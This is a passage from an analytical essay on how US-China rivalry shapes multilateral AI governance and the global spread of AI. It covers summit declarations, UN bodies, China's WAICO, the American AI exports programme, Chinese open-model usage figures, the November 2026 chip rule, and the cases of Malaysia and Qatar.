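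China was more cautious at the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out which levels of risk would be severe enough to require action. Chinese officials attended, but China did not sign. However, one Chinese company, Z.ai, joined 15 other developers in promising to publish how they would handle severe risks.

At the UN, each power backed the other's proposal. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). In July, with American support, the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution that calls on richer countries to share knowledge with poorer ones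 and transfer technology to them.

The Chinese resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI companies would not help create one. The United States supported the resolution anyway, and its investment rule took effect the following January. Governments can easily agree to a voluntary text when none of them expects to change its policies.

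The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger than Bletchley's and focused more on using AI than on its dangers. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final statement. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Some European officials were so disappointed that they considered calling for an end to the summits and working instead through existing bodies and the UN's planned scientific panel.

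The General Assembly created that panel in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says that the panel has 40 members serving three-year terms and will publish an annual report. It will summarise and analyse existing research but has no power to regulate.

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026. Countries approved the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" by the UN.

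### The New Delhi charter

Later that month, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. The countries include Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Countries at war or close to it could all endorse the text because it requires so little of them.

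The declaration's promise on access is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. According to the declaration, the charter is voluntary and aims to make the basic resources for building AI more widely available, encourage innovation suited to local needs and strengthen countries' AI industries. The endorsers only "take note of" the charter, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge it without agreeing to carry it out. The charter must also respect national laws, so the declaration would not stop the United States from refusing to license a chip export or China from restricting an AI technology.

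The declaration covers safety in less depth than the Bletchley Declaration. It calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational and welcomes a shared collection of technical tools and tests, but it never uses the word "risk". Brookings described the summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Fortune (2026) reported that some who had hoped for a real change in how the world governs AI left with mixed feelings.

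A collection of tools could still be useful to regulators that can't afford to develop their own tests, such as one in Kenya. But governments and companies would have to contribute good tools, and the declaration doesn't require them to.

### Why did the United States sign in New Delhi and not in Paris?

The two summits are comparable because the same American administration attended both, China accepted both texts, and neither text was binding. If the United States had been unwilling to share a document with China, it would have refused the New Delhi text as well.

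The United States did not immediately explain why it refused to sign in Paris, the Deccan Herald noted. CSIS later reported that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has many such passages. It mentions gender equality and human rights, calls for coordination in international governance, and reaffirms a commitment to create the UN panel and dialogue.

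India's text mentions neither human rights nor the UN. It promises to respect national sovereignty, recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. An administration that objects to international authority over AI would find such a text much easier to accept. The differences between the texts fit the reported objections well, but they can't prove which changes mattered, and the United States may also have wanted to please India.

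In his speech in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said the United States would work with partners, but warned against authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance. CSIS took this as a hint at China, and eWeek reported that he was not inclined to cooperate with China. However, Vance spent much of the speech criticising European regulation, and DW (2025) reported that he warned "excessive regulation" would deter innovation.

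A spokesperson said Britain refused to sign because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Britain apparently wanted a more substantial text, while the United States wanted a weaker one or none.

### Do voluntary texts succeed where binding ones fail?

The record partly supports the idea that both the US and China will sign broad, voluntary texts about access and skills. The New Delhi meeting and the two UN resolutions of 2024 are examples, as is the AI initiative that APEC leaders adopted in South Korea in 2025 to encourage members to build skills and infrastructure.

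But the United States and China will not always both sign a voluntary text, and in Paris they did not. They can agree on texts about subjects other than access, as they did at Bletchley, where the subject was catastrophe. Agreement on military AI has been harder. At a meeting in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a voluntary "blueprint for action" on responsible military use, but China did not. At a similar meeting in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, but neither the United States nor China did. The two countries were willing to discuss human control with each other, but would not join a wider group in setting out principles for their armed forces.

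The claim that binding oversight would fail has hardly been tested. No multilateral meeting has offered the United States and China a treaty that would let outsiders inspect their AI developers. The closest thing to a binding international law on AI is a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it under Joe Biden in September 2024, but China took no part in the negotiations. The convention excludes national security and relies mainly on countries supervising themselves. The US signature shows that an American government can sign a binding text on AI, though the current one probably would not.

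The vote on the scientific panel suggests that the Trump administration objects to more than binding rules. The panel's reports are not binding on companies, but they could influence governments that make rules, and the United States objected to the UN having such a role at all.

### Do American refusals cite China?

Lovelace objected to the UN exceeding its mandate. At a UN dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which is mainly about the signing ceremony in Shanghai that month. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump made a similar argument in November, when he told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules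 and warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

The timing also suggests that China was not the main reason for the shift in the American position on multilateral texts, which changed most when the president changed. The Biden administration had twice tightened controls on selling AI chips to China by the time of the Bletchley summit, yet it still signed the summit's declaration and sponsored a UN resolution a few months later.

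Trump accepts some government control of AI. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, points out that the administration forcefully reviews models before release, although it calls the review voluntary. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. The administration seems to object more to other countries and international bodies having a say than to oversight itself.

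Rivalry with China may still contribute indirectly to the refusals. If regulation slowed American companies, Chinese companies might overtake them, and Trump has said that he wants to preserve the American lead. But a government with no serious competitor could also dislike the UN and want its companies left alone. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that rivalry with China prevents multilateral cooperation.

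### China's own organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, a day before the city's annual AI conference. Ten were African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November Xinhua was reporting 38 founding members. The United States is not one of them and has given no public sign that it wants to join.

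The agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation of governments, based in Shanghai, with the broad aim of promoting cooperation and global governance on AI. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not a UN body.

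WAICO will mainly harmonise technical standards, help different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states. Official descriptions mention no power to inspect developers, investigate accidents or block the release of a model. Although WAICO is a treaty organisation, its members seem to have agreed to something closer to technical help than oversight.

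That help could still be valuable, and so could the influence China gains by providing it. If Tanzania adopts technical standards that Chinese engineers helped to write, its ministries may find Chinese products easier to install. China's proposed export controls would also make it easier to send AI technology abroad for cooperation between WAICO members. This gives governments a practical reason to join WAICO even if they have no interest in China's views on global governance.

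WAICO has not yet had time to do much. China was the first member to ratify the agreement, in November, and its foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organisation running. The ministry wants WAICO to focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. China's contribution of money and computing power matters more than the number of signatures, but China has not announced how much it will provide.

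### Are the forums splitting the field?

Some people see WAICO as one half of a divided system. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese approach based on open-source technology and development with an American one based on export controls. TNW reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7's work on AI. The Western side has also excluded China, which was not a member of the international network of government AI safety institutes that the United States brought together in November 2024.

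Separate forums could do damage if they produced incompatible rules. Suppose WAICO's members called a model's escape from a test environment an incident only when it harmed someone, while Western countries counted every escape. A developer could then report a harmless escape in London but not in Jakarta, and the two groups would have different figures for how often models escape. Smaller governments would also have to send their few experts to more meetings.

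However, the split is far from complete. At least 12 WAICO members also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Brazil and Indonesia also signed the texts at Bletchley and Paris. These countries have no obvious reason to choose one side when they can take Chinese training, buy American services and attend all the summits. WAICO is open to any country, at least in principle. The bigger danger for now may be that the forums repeat one another's general promises and leave nobody responsible for the harder work.

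### What could middle powers do?

Many people hoped that the New Delhi summit would give countries other than the United States and China more influence over AI. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes India's ambition to serve as a counterweight to both. India got the two countries to endorse the same declaration, which France had failed to do a year earlier, but it did so by leaving out most of what they disagree about.

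On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants countries to agree on principles before Britain passes its own AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

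The United States and China both belong to the G20, which normally works by consensus. They should find it easy to agree on beneficial uses. Both governments have spoken in favour of human control, though they may disagree about what it requires. Disclosure is harder to agree on because a report of an accident can embarrass a company or reveal how its systems work. Independent checks would be the hardest, since the checkers might need access to unreleased models and each government would want to know who employed them.

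Burnham could drop the checks to win both signatures, or keep them and risk a refusal from one or both powers. Other leaders have gone ahead without the United States before, adopting a declaration at the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg despite its boycott. But an AI agreement without the United States would leave out the developers of the strongest models. Britain might do better to ask for a small, specific commitment, such as to report, within a fixed number of days, any model that escapes its developer's control.

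Middle powers can also do some useful work without waiting for a summit. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American and Chinese models and publishes comparisons of their hacking abilities. It can test Chinese models with published weights without China's permission, but it needs companies' help to test closed models. If more countries ran such tests and agreed on how to report the results, the US and China would at least have a common set of findings to discuss.

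## Does the rivalry slow the spread of AI to other countries, or speed it up?

The United States and China compete for AI customers in other countries, which has probably brought those countries cheaper models and more offers of help. But the rivalry also gives Washington a reason to restrict chip sales to some of them. In November 2026 the US government made it harder for Malaysian companies to buy advanced chips, and four days later it agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000.

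### Joint and competing efforts

The US and China could spread AI together, for example by sharing the cost of a data centre in Kenya. They supported each other's UN resolutions on AI and development in 2024, but they do not appear to have a joint programme that funds such work.

The American programme for exporting AI would make private joint efforts difficult too. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) excludes any member, subcontractor or local partner that is based in a "country of concern", such as China, or has majority owners there. An American group in the programme could not, for example, hire the Pakistani mobile operator Zong to install its system, because Zong belongs to China Mobile. This is direct evidence that rivalry hinders joint work, because the rule depends on who owns a company rather than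 what the company would do.

Rivalry can also bring allies closer together. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with America's allies. China's new AI organisation, WAICO, promises help to its members. Countries in either group may get AI sooner because of the rivalry, even though the US and China are not working together.

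### The American export programme

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems. One stated aim was to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". David Fogel, a Commerce official, called it "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). So competition with China is an explicit reason for the programme, but that doesn't show how much AI it will spread.

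Companies apply in groups called consortia, and an American company must lead each one. Each consortium must offer a package with five parts: chips and other hardware, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The department presumes that a package has enough American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States.

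The rules are stricter for Chinese models than for other foreign models. The company behind a model must normally be at least 51% American-owned. An open-weight model from an allied country can still qualify if an American-owned company adapts, secures and supports it, but a Chinese open-weight model cannot. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its own country. For instance, this exception could allow a French developer to provide the model for a system in France, but not for one in Senegal.

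American officials may introduce a consortium to foreign governments, speed up its export licences and refer it to federal agencies that offer loans or guarantees. But the programme guarantees neither money nor a licence, and the agencies apply their own lending rules. The buyer still has to pay for the American system, so a government that can't afford one may remain unable to buy it.

The department gives some preference to markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and rival technology. A country that Chinese companies are trying to sell to may therefore get more attention from Washington than an equally needy one they have ignored. This could give a government a reason to invite a Chinese bid even if it wants to buy American.

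Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Fogel said this was three times as many as officials had expected. IANS also reported concerns that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work. On 16 November, 139 days after applications closed, the Commerce Department named its first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the programme "American SI Exports", using Trump's term for AI.

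One of the 33 consortia is led by the software company Salesforce. Its package combines Salesforce's cloud service with data-management software and AI agents that run on Salesforce's own and other companies' models (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it was evidently able to sell abroad without the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned about this sort of problem in June in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, arguing that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic policy and not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

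On 30 November the department was due to open a second phase, in which companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering all five parts. This may suit a ministry that already has computers and only wants a model for its tax office. It is too early to tell whether either phase has led to a sale that would not have happened otherwise.

### China's looser offer

Other countries can use most of what China offers without applying for it. A university in Peru can download a Qwen or DeepSeek model for free, adapt it, and keep it. The developer has paid for the training, but the university has to provide the computers, electricity and engineers. Users without suitable computers can pay a Chinese or local company to run the model for them.

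Chinese hosted services have also been cheap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compared two models that had the same score on a common test of ability in January. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, about four times as much.

Rivalry with the United States only partly explains the low prices of Chinese models. Luong points out that Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software, so developers have to charge little at home. Beijing subsidises the use of models, and some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. These subsidies are meant to support the Chinese economy, but they may also help companies charge foreigners less.

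The Chinese government also offers training. In September 2024 it promised to hold ten courses and workshops on AI for developing countries by the end of 2025, and it wants WAICO to offer more. Companies such as Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud services and data-centre equipment abroad on commercial terms. China has not published a unified set of rules for all this comparable to the American ones, so it is harder to say who qualifies or what a government must promise in return. Help with infrastructure could come with conditions that neither the provider nor the recipient makes public.

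### How widely do people use Chinese models?

Chinese open models have spread quickly among developers, but nobody has a good count of how many people use them worldwide. The usual figures come from Hugging Face and from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models from one account.

| Period | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | All downloads from Hugging Face | Chinese models overtook American ones |
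| 8 November to 8 December 2025 | Ten most-downloaded models on Hugging Face | Seven were Chinese |
| End of 2025 | Models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen | More than 100,000 |
| About a year to November 2025 | Text processed through OpenRouter | Chinese open models averaged about 13%, and nearly 30% in some weeks |

The first three findings are in Luong's paper. The first originally came from the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models, and the second from the commission's staff. The OpenRouter figures come from *State of AI*, a study that OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in December 2025.

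Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A bank might download a model once and use it to answer a million customers, while an automated testing system might download the same model every night and never show it to anyone. Hugging Face's counts also leave out downloads from Chinese websites, where companies in China can get models. Nobody downloads ChatGPT's weights, so a ranking of downloads omits the most widely used AI service.

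The most-downloaded model in the commission's count shows why downloads are a difficult measure of use. It was a small model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that writes descriptions of videos. ByteDance made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model, which ranked fifth. Video description is probably not the world's leading use of AI, and a few companies processing large video collections might account for much of the model's total.

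Counts of derivatives have a different problem. The commission's count for each model includes versions merged with another model, compressed to run on a cheaper computer, or trained for a new purpose. If three people each compress the same Qwen model and upload the result, they add three derivatives. A more recent figure, from a Just Security article on open models, is over 200,000 variants. The number may have doubled, or the second count may have used a broader definition, such as every model with a Qwen label.

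OpenRouter's data comes closer to measuring use, because it records the text that models process. However, its customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models. Large companies with OpenAI contracts usually send their requests directly to OpenAI, and requests from the ChatGPT app don't go through OpenRouter either. Because the data counts text rather than people, one programmer with a busy coding agent can also outweigh hundreds of people asking for recipes.

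None of these figures shows how much AI has spread because of the rivalry. A Brazilian start-up that adopts Qwen is a new AI user if it could not have afforded an American model, but otherwise it has only changed supplier. Surveys could separate these cases better than download counts do, by asking companies in each country what they used before and what they would use if Chinese models disappeared.

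There is better evidence that rivalry has increased the supply of models. Using Epoch AI's database, Luong counted 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models partly in response to Chinese competition. But commercial motives and the boom after ChatGPT would have produced many of these models anyway.

### The chip rule of November 2026

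Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries. A developer in Beijing might train a model in a Malaysian data centre without any chip crossing the Chinese border. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

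An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

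A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run several copies of a large model for local customers, but not enough to train a frontier one. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, so ByteDance could keep using foreign data centres to choose what TikTok users see. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or they may lose access to more chips.

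The rule's second part affects countries more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The bureau says these countries pose a higher than normal risk that someone will divert the chips to a forbidden user. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

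This gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries. Microsoft can import chips for a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian company building next door has to wait for one and may not get it. Indonesians could still rent computing power from Microsoft, so the rule may not greatly reduce how much AI they use, but it makes it harder for them to own the machines. The bureau also threatens to impose import restrictions and further chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

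The same document formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. The framework had never taken effect, so abolishing it did not make any shipments easier.

The rule could also slow the spread of AI by slowing the Chinese companies that publish models. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to overseas data centres entirely. The estimate came from unnamed sources, and Moonshot could gain from making the rule sound harmful. If the estimate is roughly right, a hospital in Nairobi that depends on free models would wait longer for each improvement.

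Chip controls affect small models less. Luong argues that the models most useful to factories are often small ones trained for a single job, such as spotting defective parts, and that these need far less computing power than a frontier model. Developers can already build such systems on China's open models. Chip controls may therefore delay the best free models but do little to stop ordinary ones from spreading.

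### Restricting Chinese models in America

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models that compares their spread to Huawei's. Its main recommendations, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), are to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as companies that use Chinese models, and warn that removing the models later would take years.

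It is unclear how many other American companies build on Chinese models. Luong cites a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who roughly estimated that 80% of American start-ups do, but this figure did not come from a survey.

The chairs' proposals are not law and are about use inside the United States, but they could still affect foreign companies. An Indian software company that supplies an American defence contractor might have to remove Qwen from its product, and it might not maintain a separate version with Qwen for customers at home.

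The other half of the report could help spread AI. If Congress paid for better American open models, people in every country could download them for free, as well as the Chinese ones. Daniels and Dohmen recommend something similar, and also suggest changing export controls and giving American companies incentives to use more permissive licences. The best American open-weight models still trail the best Chinese ones, so American developers would have to catch up before many users had a reason to switch.

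### Malaysia between two suppliers

The Malaysian state of Johor has one of the largest groups of data centres in South-East Asia, and its customers include Chinese companies such as ByteDance. Most of the advanced chips in these data centres are American designs. Malaysia has profited from the rivalry, because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips at home came to Malaysia to rent them. The November rule threatens this business. Some of the freed computing power might go to Malaysians at lower prices, but investors may also build fewer data centres.

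Malaysia has found it hard to use Chinese hardware as an alternative. In May 2025, the US government warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules. Six days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI system would use 3,000 of those chips and DeepSeek's model. The deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without giving a reason. American pressure is the obvious explanation, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

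With two suppliers, a Malaysian hospital can use an American hosted model for difficult cases and run a Chinese open model on its own machines for confidential records. It can also ask each supplier to match the other's price. If Washington cut off foreign access to a hosted model, as it did for a few weeks in June 2026, the hospital would still have the Chinese model. If Beijing used its proposed export controls to stop new releases, the hospital could keep running its existing copy, although that copy would gradually become outdated.

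In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open weights give a government more control than a hosted service does, because no supplier can take them away. Grogan is writing mainly about the US government, which can buy all the chips it needs. The argument is only partly right for Malaysia. Running a published model takes chips, and under the November rule a Malaysian company needs Washington's permission to buy more of the best ones. Malaysia can therefore protect itself against losing a model much more easily than against losing its supply of chips.

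Chinese models carry their own risks. Luong cites American government tests that found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyberattack than comparable American ones, and warns that Chinese models may censor political subjects. Using a service hosted by a Chinese company could also expose private data. Running the weights locally avoids the privacy risk but not the other two.

### Qatar's bargain

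Qatar has received better terms than Malaysia, at least on paper. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement, announced on 23 November, to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The chips would cost tens of billions of dollars. In return, Qatar accepts rules on physical security, remote access and checks on who the customers are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

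Few countries could pay for a deal like Qatar's. Qatar can also offer cheap energy and investment in the United States, and Washington has a strategic interest in keeping Chinese technology out of the Gulf. Rivalry probably helped Qatar get the chips, since the Commerce Department presents the deal as a way to secure America's lead in AI. But Qatar is a close American partner and a rich customer, so Nvidia would have wanted to sell to it even if China had no AI industry.

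The deal also ties Qatar to the United States. If the two governments fell out, Washington could stop approving deliveries and give orders to the American companies that run the larger share of the chips. QAI would keep the chips it had already installed and could download Chinese models to run on them. But Washington has discouraged that use of American chips, and it is unclear from the announcement whether QAI may do this.

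Competition does much less for countries that have neither money nor strategic importance. Malawi's health ministry can download the same Chinese models as QAI, and for simple tasks it could run a small one on an ordinary computer. To run a larger one, it would need chips, reliable electricity and engineers, and neither the US nor China has promised to pay for those.
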